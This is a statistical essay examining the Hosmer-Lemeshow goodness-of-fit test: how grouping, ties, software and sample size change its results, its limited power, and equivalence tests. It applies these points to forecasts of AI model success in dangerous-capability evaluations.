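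Moving a single birth across a cutpoint can noticeably change the result. For example, suppose two neighbouring groups of 19 births have predictions close to 0.3, one with three more low-weight births than expected and the other with two fewer. They contribute about 2.3 and 1.0 to C. If one low-weight birth moves from the second group to the first, the gaps between observed and expected counts become 3.7 and −2.7, and the contributions rise to about 3.3 and 1.9. Adding this increase to Stata's result would lower the p-value from 0.127 to about 0.07.

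Hosmer and colleagues concluded from other tests that the model did not fit well, and adding two interactions improved it. The passing results from five packages were therefore falsely reassuring. Those software versions are now decades old, but Allison (2014) warned in *Alternatives to the Hosmer-Lemeshow Test* that p-values could still differ dramatically between packages with the same number of groups.

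Even within one package, the result can depend on which outcome the analyst calls a success. The formula for C treats successes and failures alike, but swapping them can change the groups. IBM, which makes the statistics package SPSS, explains in a support note that most grouping algorithms, including its own, start from the smallest predicted probability. If success becomes failure, every p becomes 1 − p, and the algorithm starts from the other end of the list. According to IBM, the groups are unique only if the number of cases is a multiple of ten and no ties fall at the cutpoints.

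### Ties and row order

Cases often share the same prediction when a forecaster uses round numbers or a model attempts the same task several times. If a cutpoint falls among these cases, many programs split them by the order of the rows in the file.

For the 100 tasks, the p-value can depend heavily on how the file orders tasks with the same prediction. Three groups of nearly equal size hold 33, 34 and 33 tasks, so the first cutpoint falls among the ten tasks predicted at 0.35, three of which succeeded, and the second among the ten predicted at 0.65, six of which succeeded. If the file lists successes before failures at each prediction, the first group gets all three successes at 0.35 and the last group gets three failures at 0.65, which gives a C of 12.48 and a p-value of 0.006. If the file lists failures first, C is 4.81 and the p-value is 0.19.

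This can easily happen by accident. Evaluators often record results as counts, such as six successes in ten attempts, and a natural way to convert these into rows is to list the six successes and then the four failures. When Ebrahim and colleagues did this with a beetle dataset, the test rejected the model with a p-value below 0.0000001. When they shuffled the tied rows instead, the p-value ranged from 0.006 to 0.78, depending on the order.

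Bertolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2000), in *One model, several results*, ran the test on 1,393 intensive-care patients in all possible orders. They got about a million different p-values, from 0.01 to 0.95, for the same model and patients. The order can affect the result when there are fewer distinct combinations of inputs than patients, so that some patients share a prediction.

Ebrahim and colleagues sensibly recommend either breaking ties at random or keeping tied cases in one group. Breaking ties at random prevents the order of the file from systematically creating a misfit, but the test's conclusion may then depend on the random numbers, as the beetle data show. Keeping ties together gives the same answer every time but makes the groups unequal, which the formula for C allows. Petersen (1996), in *Evaluation of the Hosmer-Lemeshow global goodness-of-fit statistic...*, also advises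 against separating ties to make groups equal.

An analyst who keeps tied cases together must still decide whether those on a cutpoint go into the group below or above it. Petersen compared two methods that never split ties and found only slight differences in their conclusions.

### Eighty ways to group the same predictions

Henzi and colleagues made the widest comparison of grouping rules, using data on 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan in 2005, 22% of whom defaulted. They fitted a logistic model to 12,000 customers, used another 12,000 to correct its predictions, and tested the predictions on the remaining 6,000. They ran 80 versions of the test, combining five grouping rules with every number of groups from 5 to 20.

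The uncorrected logistic model failed all 80, with p-values close to zero. For predictions this bad, the choice of groups made no difference.

The correction was isotonic regression, which replaces the original predictions with the best-fitting step function that never decreases as the original prediction rises. Everyone on the same step gets the same prediction, so the corrected predictions contain many ties. Their Hosmer-Lemeshow p-values ranged from 0.00 to 0.91.

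| Grouping rule | Range of p-values | Rejections in 16 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-sized, cutpoint cases go to the lower group | 0.15 to 0.86 | 0 |
| Equal-sized, cutpoint cases go to the upper group | 0.28 to 0.91 | 0 |
| Equal-sized, ties split with non-defaults first | 0.01 to 0.38 | 3 |
| Equal-sized, ties split with defaults first | all 0.00 | 16 |
| Equal-width | 0.00 to 0.77 | 5 |

With 12 groups, moving values equal to a cutpoint from one neighboring group to the other changed the p-value from 0.15 to 0.91. With equal-width groups, going from 11 groups to 12 changed it from 0.77 to 0.02. Henzi and colleagues conclude that a researcher could get the result they want by choosing the grouping. They say about half of the tests led to rejection, but their detailed results show 24 rejections out of 80, or 30%.

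The 80 versions are not equally reasonable, however. Nineteen of the 24 rejections come from the two rules that sort tied cases by outcome, which no careful analyst would do on purpose, so most of the contradictory results are avoidable. The other five come from equal-width groups. Under the two equal-sized rules that keep ties together, the test never rejected the predictions, which agrees with Petersen's finding, although the p-values varied widely. With equal-width groups, the result still depends on the number of groups, since the test rejected the predictions with 9 and 12 groups but not with 10 and 11.

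Henzi and colleagues also tried a smoother correction that averages 100 staircases. The p-values still ranged from 0.00 to 0.53, and sorting tied predictions with defaults first still led to rejection in 15 of 16 tests.

### Does it help to fix the groups in advance?

A defender of the test can accept these results and still argue that it works. If the analyst fixes the groups before seeing the outcomes, the test should reject calibrated predictions about 5% of the time, however the groups are chosen. Different groupings give different results because they are sensitive to different errors.

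Simulations support the first part of this defence. Using ten equal-sized groups, Henzi and colleagues rejected between 4.5% and 6.2% of calibrated predictions, depending on the sample size. Ebrahim and colleagues found rejection rates close to 5% in all 25 of their settings with ten groups. These results depend on how the groups are formed, however. With 20,000 cases in more than 3,000 groups, the rejection rate reached 11.7% in a setting where most predictions were close to 0 or 1. Canary and colleagues found that the statistic did not follow its usual distribution when they formed groups from the inputs instead of the predicted probabilities.

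In *The Hosmer-Lemeshow Goodness of Fit Test*, Rivera, Williams and colleagues made an extreme comparison, running the test with the usual ten groups and again with ten groups formed at random. Random groups mix high and low predictions, so errors at different points on the scale tend to cancel. With 100 cases and the strongest curve they tried, the test rejected the incorrect model 62% of the time with the usual groups and 38% with random groups. It rejected correct models about 10% of the time with either grouping, a higher rate than in the other simulations.

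When the model was correct, the two versions gave the same result about 85% of the time. Two independent tests that each reject 10% of the time would agree 82% of the time, so a false alarm from one version was little help in predicting a false alarm from the other. Someone free to choose between the versions could exploit this, because the figures imply that at least one version rejects a correct model about 17% of the time, while both do so only 2% or 3% of the time.

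The danger is greater when the model is wrong and the analyst wants it to pass. In the case where the test with the usual groups detected the curve 62% of the time, the two versions of the test agreed 60% of the time, which implies that both rejected the model only about 30% of the time. An analyst who tried both and reported the more favourable result would roughly halve the chance of a rejection. An AI company that wants to show its predictions are reliable has an incentive to do this.

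Fixing the groups in advance removes this freedom. It would also rule out the p-value of 0.047 in the 100-task example, because the first 30 tasks were grouped together because their outcomes already looked wrong. An effective plan specifies the number of groups, how their sizes are set, how cutpoints and ties are handled, which outcome counts as a success, and which software is used. Ebrahim and El-Kotory describe another safeguard, a test called BAGofT, which searches for the most revealing groups in one part of the data and tests them on the other. Splitting the data keeps the Type I error rate correct but leaves fewer outcomes for the test.

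The choice of groups is just as arbitrary when it is fixed in advance. In the birth-weight study, each package's grouping rule was set before the data arrived, so nobody selected a favourable grouping, yet the p-values ranged from 0.020 to 0.159. If one evaluator had committed in advance to BMDPLR and another to any of the other five packages, the first would have rejected the model and the second would have passed it, even though both followed their plans. The 5% error rate describes how a procedure performs over many datasets, so it is not a reason to prefer one evaluator's verdict on this dataset to the other's.

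The choice of groups is easier to defend if it matches a decision. Suppose an evaluator plans to skip full runs on every task with a prediction below 0.2. A cutpoint at 0.2 then stops errors below 0.2 from cancelling errors above it. In the 100-task example, the first group has 20 tasks, with 2 expected successes and 5 observed, and the second has 80, with 48 expected and 51 observed. C is 5.47 and the p-value is 0.065, compared with 0.30 for two groups of 50. The predictions still pass, although the model succeeded on a quarter of the tasks that the evaluator would have skipped.

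## Which errors the test detects and which it misses

Once the groups are fixed, an analyst can calculate how often the test will detect a particular error, even before collecting any outcomes. This detection rate, called the test's power, depends mainly on how large the error is and how many cases share it. The test misses some errors no matter how many cases there are, because they cancel out among cases with the same prediction.

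### Calculating the power

Let n be the number of cases in a group, p their predicted probability, and d the gap between their true probability and p. The sum over the groups,

λ = Σ n d² / [p(1 − p)],

is the test's *noncentrality*. If the predictions are calibrated, λ is zero, and on new data C averages g, the number of groups. Errors raise the average to about g + λ. C then roughly follows a noncentral chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared bell-curve variables whose means are not all zero. Doubling the number of cases doubles λ, and doubling every gap quadruples it.

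Suppose a forecaster gives 100 new tasks probabilities close to 0.5, and the true probabilities are all 10 percentage points higher. Each task adds 0.1²/0.25 = 0.04 to the sum, so λ is 4. The ten-group test rejects when C exceeds 18.31, so it detects this error only about 21% of the time.

A much simpler test, which uses only the total number of successes, detects the error more often. The forecaster expects 50 successes, with a standard deviation of 5, and the model achieves 60 on average. The test statistic is the squared gap between the observed and expected totals, divided by the variance of the total. With one degree of freedom and a cutoff of 3.84, the test detects the error about 52% of the time. Reaching 80% power requires a λ of 16.2, or roughly 406 tasks, with the ten-group test, but only 7.85, or 196 tasks, with the test of the total.

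The ten-group test is weaker because it divides the evidence among ten small groups. In each group of ten tasks, the model succeeds about once more than expected, but chance alone typically moves the count by 1.6. Ten such gaps raise the average of C from 10 to 14, which is less than one standard deviation (4.5). Nearly all the gaps are in the same direction, which is unlikely by chance, but C does not depend on their direction. *Risk Models for Breast Cancer and Their Validation*, a review of medical risk models, also attributes the limited power of such tests to their many degrees of freedom.

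Someone who worries only about underestimates can gain more power with a one-sided test of the total number of successes, which rejects only when there are too many. This test detects the same error 64% of the time and needs about 155 tasks for 80% power.

The test of the total, however, misses errors that cancel between groups. The table compares three errors for 100 tasks in ten groups, with every prediction close to 0.5. All three have a λ of about 4, so the ten-group test detects them equally often.

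| True probabilities | Power of ten-group test | Power of test of total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in all ten groups | 21% | 52% |
| 0.6 in five groups, 0.4 in the other five | 21% | 5% |
| 0.82 in one group, 0.5 in the other nine | 21% | 10% |

If a new AI model is generally stronger than the forecaster expected, most of the true probabilities will lie above the predictions, as in the first row. The ten-group test is at its greatest disadvantage in detecting this kind of error.

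Detection also depends on where the error falls on the probability scale. A gap of 5 percentage points adds 0.01 per task to λ when the prediction is 0.5, but 0.053 when it is 0.05, because the number of successes varies less by chance at 0.05. The formula is only approximate at such low probabilities because it uses the variance implied by the prediction instead of the true variance.

In one medical study, the test seems to have missed a large uniform error. *A Cross‐Nationally Validated Nomogram for Cardiometabolic Multimorbidity in Overweight/Obese Older Adults* applied a model developed on Chinese data to an American cohort. The cohort had 1.5 times as many cases of disease as the model predicted, but C was 6.63 and the p-value was 0.577. According to the study, the test has limited power against this kind of error.

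But low power can explain the result only if the model expected few cases. C is always at least the squared difference between the observed and expected totals divided by the sum of the group variances, however the cases are grouped. With a C of 6.63, the observed total can exceed the expected total by 51% only if the model expected about 25 cases or fewer. In a larger cohort, the reported C must have been computed from different predictions, perhaps ones already corrected for the excess. The same check works whenever a passing p-value is reported alongside a badly wrong total.

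### Curves, interactions and link functions

A fitted logistic model's predicted probabilities always add up to the number of events in the data it was fitted to, so on that data the test can only detect other errors. Hosmer and colleagues measured how often it detects them. They generated outcomes from a known formula, fitted a simpler logistic model with a single input x, and tested the fit at the 5% level with ten equal-sized groups. The values of x were always spread evenly between −3 and 3. They repeated this 500 times for each error, with 100 and with 500 cases, so their rejection rates are accurate to within about 2 percentage points in most settings.

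The first kind of error was omitting an x² term from the fitted model, which assumed that the log-odds were a straight line when they were actually curved. Hosmer and colleagues fixed the true probability at 0.05 for x = −1.5 and at 0.95 for x = 3, and varied its value at x = −3, which they called J. At J = 0.01, the true log-odds are almost straight. At J = 0.05, they bend enough to make the fitted probabilities wrong by about 8 percentage points at some values of x. At J = 0.4, the true probability falls and then rises as x increases, which a straight-line model cannot reproduce.

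The second was an omitted interaction. A randomly chosen half of the cases had a characteristic that made the probability rise faster with x. At x = −3 the true probability was 0.1 for all cases. At x = 3 it was 0.2 without the characteristic and, in the strongest version, 0.9 with it. The fitted model left the characteristic out.

The third was a wrong link function. A link function is the rule that turns the weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The logistic link uses the logistic formula, while the probit link uses the cumulative bell curve, and the two differ mainly for probabilities near 0 and 1.

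| Error | Rejections, 100 cases | Rejections, 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted curve, J = 0.01 | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Omitted curve, J = 0.05 | 29.1% | 80.0% |
| Omitted curve, J = 0.1 | 52.6% | 97.0% |
| Omitted curve, J = 0.4 | 94.9% | 100% |
| Omitted interaction, weakest | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Omitted interaction, strongest | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Probit link | 2.2% | 21.8% |
| Asymmetric link | 16.6% | 29.8% |

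The test is good at detecting curves. With 500 cases, it detects even the modest curve at J = 0.05 four times out of five, but with 100 cases it usually misses that curve.

The test is poor at detecting a wrong link function, but this often does little harm because probit and logistic models give nearly the same probabilities over most of the scale. It matters more when a forecast has to distinguish very small probabilities, such as 0.01 and 0.001, because the two links differ most in the tails. Hosmer and colleagues point out that only a small proportion of the predictions lie there.

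Fixed cutpoints detect some errors more often than equal-sized groups do, and others less often. With 500 cases, fixed cutpoints detected the probit link 32.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for equal-sized groups. They detected the curve at J = 0.05 40.0% of the time, half as often as equal-sized groups did.

The interaction results are the most troubling. With the strongest interaction, two cases with the same x can have true probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, yet the test rejects the model about as often as it would reject a correct one. Increasing the sample from 100 to 500 hardly helps. None of the nine tests in the comparison did much better; the highest rejection rate among them was 11.2%.

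### Errors among cases with the same prediction

The fitted model in the interaction study uses only x, so it gives the same prediction to cases with the same x, with or without the characteristic. At x = 0, their true probabilities are 0.50 with it and 0.14 without it, which average 0.32, and by a rough calculation the model predicts 0.30. Its predictions stay within about 2 points of the average over most of the range. The groups contain both kinds of case in similar numbers, so errors like the 20 and −16 points at x = 0 nearly cancel, and λ is less than 1 even with 500 cases. That implies a rejection rate of 7% or 8%, close to the 6.8% in the simulation.

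More groups would not solve this problem. An extra cutpoint can separate predictions of 0.2 and 0.4, but no cutpoint can separate two cases that both have a prediction of 0.3. Grouping by the omitted characteristic would reveal the error. Among 500 cases, the fitted model predicts about 81 successes in each half, but on average one half has 36 and the other has 125.

The test detects an omitted interaction more easily if the interaction also bends the average relationship between x and the outcome. When Hosmer and colleagues widened the range of x to between −6 and 6, the test's power to detect the strongest interaction rose to around 40% with 100 cases. More of the predictions then lay at the upper end, where the fitted model was furthest from the true probabilities.

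Yang and Yang found a similar effect when they omitted a variable. They generated outcomes from x₁ and a second variable that was roughly the square of x₁, then fitted a model with x₁ alone. The test rejected that model in about 95% of runs, because leaving out the second variable had the same effect as leaving out a squared term.

Whether the missed interaction counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues) distinguishes four levels of calibration. Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction equal the overall success rate. Weak calibration also requires that the predictions be neither too extreme nor too cautious overall. Moderate calibration is calibration in the ordinary sense. Strong calibration requires the prediction to be right for every combination of inputs, which the paper describes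 as utopian.

The Hosmer-Lemeshow test is an approximate check of moderate calibration. The model in the interaction study is close to moderately calibrated, so it reasonably passes the test. But analysts often take a pass to mean that the model has the right form, which is a claim about strong calibration. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* makes the same distinction between the risk among people with the same inputs and the risk among people with the same prediction. These risks can differ when many combinations of inputs lead to the same prediction.

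In dangerous-capability evaluations, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test can miss large errors in individual predictions. Suppose a forecaster predicts a model's success on 100 cyber tasks from the time they take human experts, and every prediction is close to 0.5. Half of the tasks involve attacking websites, and the model's true chance of success on each is 0.8. The other half involve analysing compiled programs, and its chance on each is 0.2. Every prediction is therefore wrong by about 30 percentage points. But if each of the test's ten groups contains five tasks of each kind, the predicted number of successes per group is about 5, which matches the true average.

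The test is even less likely to reject these predictions than predictions that are right for every task. The true variance of each group's count is 10 × 0.16 = 1.6, but the formula uses 2.5. C therefore averages 6.4 instead of 10, and it exceeds the cutoff far less than 1% of the time. If the tasks were instead split into two groups by kind, each group would have 25 expected successes, but the actual counts would average 40 and 10. C would then be around 36, well above the cutoff of 5.99.

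An evaluator can run that second test on new outcomes with the ordinary formula if the groups were chosen in advance. Groups formed from the inputs require a different statistic when the test is run on the data used to fit the model, and Canary and colleagues found that Tsiatis's statistic followed its stated distribution in that setting. Tygert and Ward (2013) report in *Testing goodness-of-fit for logistic regression* that taking account of variables the model omits can increase power by orders of magnitude. To get this gain, the evaluator still has to record the relevant variable and suspect that it matters.

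For this reason, Bacchetti, in *Hosmer-Lemeshow Test (H-L Test)*, treats the test mainly as a sign of "due diligence". It does not replace checking a plausible interaction or curve directly, and it does not address whether the analyst chose the right variables.

### Published models that passed

Yang and Yang looked for omitted information in published medical research. They took models from four of the papers they had reproduced and either added variables from the same datasets or recorded an existing variable in more detail. They tested whether each larger model fitted significantly better.

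In all four papers, models that passed the Hosmer-Lemeshow test could still be improved. A reproduced model of 198 tuberculosis patients passed with a p-value of 0.44, but adding three variables improved it (p = 0.0007). A model of more than 76,000 people passed easily, but adding four variables improved it (p = 0.0015). In a study of injured patients, dividing a severity score into three categories instead of two improved the model (p < 0.0001).

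Yang and Yang conclude that the test improperly certifies misspecified models, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The test did detect a problem in one of the four models, of attitudes to COVID-19 vaccination, which failed with every number of groups. For the tuberculosis and 76,000-person models, Yang and Yang selected the extra variables by searching the same data they then used to test them, so the p-values overstate the evidence. More fundamentally, a model can leave out a useful variable and still be calibrated. Adding the variable may separate high-risk from low-risk patients who previously shared a prediction, even if that prediction was correct on average.

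In another experiment, Yang and Yang replaced the real outcomes in one dataset with random ones that had a 90% chance of success, and fitted a separate model to each input. In about 98% of runs, every model passed. None of the inputs had any predictive value, so Yang and Yang are right to present this as a warning against using the test to choose variables. But a model that predicts about 0.9 for everyone is calibrated when everyone's chance is 0.9, so a test of calibration should pass it.

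### Trivial errors in very large samples

Because λ grows in proportion to the number of cases, the test will detect any error that does not cancel within the groups if it has enough cases. In the example with predictions near 0.5, detecting a uniform error of 10 percentage points with 80% power required 406 tasks. Detecting an error of 1 point requires 100 times as many, about 40,600. With that many tasks, the test would usually reject predictions that were off by 1 point, even though few decisions would change because a probability was 0.51 instead of 0.50.

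Kramer and Zimmerman (2007), in *Assessing the calibration of mortality benchmarks in critical care*, showed that larger samples make the test more likely to reject a model for a small calibration error. They simulated intensive-care patients whose risk of death depended on 23 variables, with 1,000 datasets of each size. When the model fit perfectly, sample size did not affect the test. When observed mortality differed from predicted mortality by 0.4%, the test rejected 10% of models with 5,000 patients, 34% with 10,000 and 100% with 50,000.

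The rejection rate can rise with sample size even when the model's error shrinks. Liu and Fernández (2020), in *Discussion on “Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models...”*, tested a version of the method for outcomes with several ordered categories. They omitted an interaction whose weight was 0.05 with 100,000 cases and 0.04 with a million. With three categories, the rejection rate was 10.1% in the smaller sample and 71.5% in the larger one.

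These rejections are statistically correct, since the null hypothesis is exact calibration and the predictions violate it. But almost no real model is exactly calibrated. A large sample doesn't guarantee rejection, though. Lemeshow describes an intensive-care model fitted to 37,913 patients that passed the test with all 28 group counts tried, from 10 to 1,000.

Lemeshow, with Paul and Pennell, published a rule in 2013 that offsets the extra power by using more groups. For up to 1,000 cases, the analyst uses ten groups. For 1,000 to 25,000 cases, m of which are successes, the number of groups is

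g = max[10, min(m/2, (n − m)/2, 2 + 8(n/1000)²)],

where n is now the total number of cases. The rule gives 34 groups for 2,000 cases and 130 for 4,000, provided there are enough successes and failures.

Under the rule's last term, a fitted model has g − 2 = 8(n/1000)² degrees of freedom, so C has a standard deviation of 4(n/1000) when the predictions are calibrated. Because λ also grows in proportion to n, an error that raises C by half a standard deviation with 1,000 cases will raise it by about half a standard deviation with 4,000.

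However, the groups shrink as the sample grows. Each group has 100 cases in a sample of 1,000, 31 in a sample of 4,000, and about five in a sample of 25,000, for which the last term gives 5,002 groups. Lemeshow recommends at least five cases per group. Above 25,000 cases, the number of groups defaults to half the number of successes, which grows too slowly to offset λ, so the test again becomes too powerful.

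Rare outcomes cause the same problem at smaller sample sizes. With 4,000 tasks and 60 successes, the m/2 term limits the test to 30 groups instead of 130. The power then no longer matches the benchmark, and two suites of the same size can have very different numbers of groups because one was harder. In simulations for *A modified Hosmer–Lemeshow test for large data sets*, Yu, Xu and Zhu (2017) also found that the rule performs poorly for some models, even within its intended range.

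For larger datasets, Lemeshow describes a method in which the analyst draws 100 subsets of 5,000 cases, runs the test on each, and concludes that the model fits badly if more than ten subsets give a p-value below 0.05. In simulations, this method rejected the true model too often when the full dataset had fewer than 100,000 cases, so neither method is reliable between 25,000 and 100,000 cases. Connelly and Lalonde propose another resampling method, for data with hundreds of thousands or millions of cases, in *Examining Model Fit for Logistic Regression on Large Data Sets*.

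A suite with a few hundred outcomes is far too small for this to matter, but it could matter for pooled records as large as those of Krsteski and Meyer. An evaluator who used the 2013 rule on part of such a dataset would be implicitly adopting a standard about as sensitive as a ten-group test on 1,000 cases, regardless of how large an error the safety decision could tolerate.

Nattino, Pennell and Lemeshow (2020), in *Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models in large samples*, address the problem more directly with a measure of error that does not depend on sample size, √(λ/n), where n is again the total number of cases. For the forecaster whose predictions near 0.5 were 10 points too low, it equals 0.2 with either 100 or 100,000 tasks, so the analyst can judge the size of the error separately from the amount of data.

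## What a passed test establishes

People who treat a passed Hosmer-Lemeshow test as a certificate make two inferences. They first infer that the predictions are calibrated because the test did not reject them. They then infer that an evaluator can rely on calibrated predictions when deciding, for example, whether a new AI model needs safeguards.

The first step is common in published research. *Socio-demographic effects on role assignment and associated occupational health and safety issues*, a study of small-scale gold mining in Ghana, gives p-values of 0.944, 0.981 and 0.554 for three models and concludes that the models fitted the data accurately because these values exceed 0.05.

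A passed Hosmer-Lemeshow test supports only the claim that the test found no error in the predictions. To "certify" predictions can also mean showing that the error is smaller than a stated tolerance, such as 10 percentage points, or, most strongly, that each prediction is right for its own task. A decision about safeguards requires at least that the error be within a tolerance, because a large enough error can put a prediction on the wrong side of the threshold for acting.

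### From "not rejected" to "calibrated"

Suppose a forecaster's predictions are all near 0.5, and an evaluator thinks they are equally likely to be calibrated or 10 points too low. With 100 tasks, the ten-group test passes calibrated predictions 95% of the time. Its power to detect the 10-point error is 21%, so it passes predictions with that error 79% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the predictions are calibrated is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.79), or 55%, only 5 points higher than before the test. A rejection would have raised the probability of the error from 50% to 0.21/(0.21 + 0.05), or 81%.

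With 406 tasks, the power is 80%. A pass then raises the probability of calibration to 83%, and a rejection raises the probability of the error to 94%. How strongly a pass supports calibration therefore depends on the power, which a p-value alone does not give.

An evaluator can also calculate how large an error could remain after a pass, using Nattino, Pennell and Lemeshow's measure of error, ε = √(λ/n). This measure is 0.2 when predictions near 0.5 are all off by 10 points. In the worked example with 100 tasks, C was 11.92 and the predictions passed. If ε were about 0.38, C would be 11.92 or lower only 5% of the time, so the result is evidence against errors larger than that. But an ε of 0.38 corresponds to a 19-point error in every prediction near 0.5, and the pass does not rule out smaller errors.

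The same calculation gives a much lower limit on the error for an intensive-care model that Lemeshow checked on 4,212 new patients. With ten groups, the p-value was 0.16. The upper limit for ε is about 0.066, which means an error of 2.6 percentage points for patients whose risk is 0.2. Both sets of predictions passed, but only the second pass rules out errors that would worry most decision makers.

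Even this calculation covers only errors that remain after averaging within each group. Running more tests may not expose the errors that average out. Ebrahim and El-Kotory applied ten tests to the low-birth-weight model without its two interactions, and eight, including Hosmer-Lemeshow (p = 0.26), did not reject it at the 5% level. The p-values of the two tests that did reject it are only approximate on such sparse data. Ebrahim and El-Kotory conclude that no procedure can guarantee that a logistic model fits.

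### Making excessive error the null hypothesis

To show that the error is smaller than a set tolerance, an evaluator can use an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the error is at least as large as the tolerance, so a pass requires strong evidence that the error is smaller. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, recommend this kind of test for experts who give ranges for unknown quantities. They consider it worse to accept a poorly calibrated expert than to reject a good one, and the ordinary test does not control the risk of accepting a poorly calibrated expert.

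Suppose a forecaster gives each task in a group a probability close to 0.5, and the evaluator will tolerate an error of up to 10 points. The equivalence test has two null hypotheses, that the true success rate is 0.4 or lower and that it is 0.6 or higher. The predictions pass only if the data reject both at the 5% level. If the true error is zero, the number of independent tasks needed for 80% power is about

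n = p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)² / δ² = 0.25 × 8.56 / 0.01 ≈ 214,

where δ is the tolerance. The 1.645 comes from the 5% level. The 1.282 comes from the 80% power, which allows a 10% chance of failing on each side.

With 214 tasks, the forecaster expects 107 successes and passes the equivalence test if the model achieves between 98 and 116. An ordinary test of the same group would pass anything from 93 to 121. With fewer tasks, the ordinary test becomes easier to pass and the equivalence test becomes harder. With 20 tasks, the ordinary test passes any result from 6 to 14 successes, while the equivalence test fails even exactly the expected 10, because 20 tasks are too few to rule out a true rate of 0.4 or 0.6. By the same approximation, no result from fewer than 68 tasks can pass the equivalence test.

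The figure of 214 is optimistic because it assumes perfect predictions. If the predictions are off by 5 points, which is still within the tolerance, reaching 80% power takes about 620 tasks.

Certifying all ten groups separately takes ten times as many tasks as certifying one, or about 2,140 if every group has predictions near 0.5. Each group then has an 80% chance of passing, so the chance that all ten pass is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Raising that to 80% requires a 98% chance for each group, which takes about 387 tasks per group, or 3,870 in total. The evaluator can still test each group at the 5% level, because if any group's error exceeds the tolerance, that group will pass no more than 5% of the time, and so will the whole set.

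A suite of 50 tasks falls far short of these numbers, and repeated attempts at the same tasks do not count as several hundred independent tasks. Dharmarathne and colleagues had the same difficulty with human experts. In one of their datasets, 58 experts each answered 13 calibration questions about the Great Barrier Reef. With a tolerance of 5 points, the formula above requires about 550 questions to certify an expert whose 80% ranges contain the true value exactly 80% of the time. They conclude that formal testing of experts may be prohibitively expensive.

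### One-sided tests and the choice of tolerance

If only underestimates of danger matter, the evaluator needs to reject just one null hypothesis, that the true success rate exceeds the prediction by 10 percentage points or more. For predictions near 0.5, rejecting it takes about 155 tasks.

The ordinary one-sided test of the total needs as many tasks for 80% power as the equivalence version, but the two tests limit different errors to 5%. The ordinary test rejects correct predictions 5% of the time and passes predictions that are 10 points too low 20% of the time. The equivalence version passes those low predictions 5% of the time and rejects correct ones 20% of the time. In this example, where the forecaster expects 77.5 successes, the ordinary test passes the predictions if there are at most 87 successes, and the equivalence version passes them only if there are at most 82. The stricter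 equivalence version usually makes more sense for dangerous capabilities.

A test can include a tolerance and still put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, proposes one-sided checks for systems that predict a range of values, such as a robot's possible positions. The checks reject only ranges that are too narrow and allow an error that engineers choose in advance, typically 1 to 5 percentage points. But the null hypothesis is that the error lies within this tolerance, so small samples again make it easier to pass. In one of these checks, with 100 predictions and a tolerance of 5 points, a system passes even if its 90% ranges contain the true value only 73% of the time. Valentin calls this a one-sided equivalence test, but passing means only that the test did not reject the null hypothesis.

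A forecaster can also pass a one-sided test by exaggerating. One who gives every task a probability of 0.95 will almost never underestimate the danger by 10 points, but these predictions cannot help an evaluator decide which tasks deserve full runs. The evaluator therefore needs a separate limit on overestimates, which can be looser.

The tolerance should depend on the decision. Suppose an evaluator plans to skip full runs on tasks whose chance of success is below 0.2. For a group of tasks with predictions of 0.10, the evaluator can tolerate an underestimate of almost 10 percentage points, and a one-sided equivalence test needs about 83 tasks. For predictions of 0.15, the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and the test needs about 370 tasks. A single tolerance for the whole scale would be too strict for some groups or too loose for others.

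The people who must answer for a wrong decision, such as a regulator or the staff responsible for safeguards, should set the tolerance before anyone sees the outcomes. A forecaster or company that wants to pass has an incentive to choose a wide tolerance, and someone who already knows the results can choose one just wide enough for the forecasts to pass.

### The 2020 modification

Nattino and colleagues also used their measure of error in a modified test for large samples. Its null hypothesis is that ε is at most a chosen value ε₀, rather than that calibration is perfect (ε = 0). The test compares the usual statistic C with a noncentral chi-square distribution whose noncentrality is ε₀²n, so the cutoff rises with the sample size.

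According to the software's documentation, *Modified Hosmer-Lemeshow Test for Large Samples*, the default ε₀ is the error expected from a model that would get a p-value of 0.05 with a million cases. With ten groups, this is about 0.003, or an error of 0.14 percentage points on every prediction near 0.5. With a few hundred tasks, the default has almost no effect on the test because the cutoff stays at about 18.3.

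An evaluator can choose a larger ε₀, but this makes the test easier to pass. With 100 new tasks and ε₀ = 0.2 (a 10-point tolerance near 0.5), the cutoff rises from 18.3 to about 25. Predictions that are wrong by 20 points, twice the tolerance, would pass about half the time. The modified test is designed to avoid rejecting acceptable models, but a pass does not prove that a model is acceptable.

Liu and Fernández also ran the modified test in the simulations where the ordinary version rejected up to 71.5% of models with small errors, and it never rejected one, even with a million cases. The modified test is meant to tolerate small errors, but a mistake in the formula may explain this result. They give the noncentrality as ε₀n instead of ε₀²n, which would put the cutoff for a million cases in the thousands. With the correct formula, the modified test should have rejected roughly one in six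 datasets in the setting where the ordinary test rejected 71.5%. The simulations are therefore little evidence of how well the modified test works.

The same measure of error, ε, can support an equivalence test. The software can calculate a two-sided confidence interval for ε, and if the upper end of a 90% interval is below the tolerance, the data support the claim that the error is acceptable. For a tolerance of 0.2 and calibrated predictions near 0.5, this takes about 430 tasks for 80% power, far fewer than certifying ten groups separately, because the test certifies only an average across the groups. The predictions for one group could be wrong by more than 30 percentage points while those for the other nine are exactly right, and ε would still be no more than 0.2.

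### From "calibrated" to "reliable for a decision"

Even proof of calibration would not show that predictions are useful. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) points out that a constant forecast equal to the average success rate has a calibration error of zero. C is also zero if all tied predictions stay in one group. Such a forecast, like Forecaster A's 0.5 for every task, cannot help an evaluator choose between tasks. It does help predict how many tasks the model will complete in total, provided the forecaster knew the rate in advance.

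Matta and colleagues add that predictions calibrated on a whole benchmark can be badly wrong for one topic or level of difficulty within it. Passing the test on a mix of easy and hard tasks therefore does not show that predictions are calibrated for the hard ones, which may matter most for safety.

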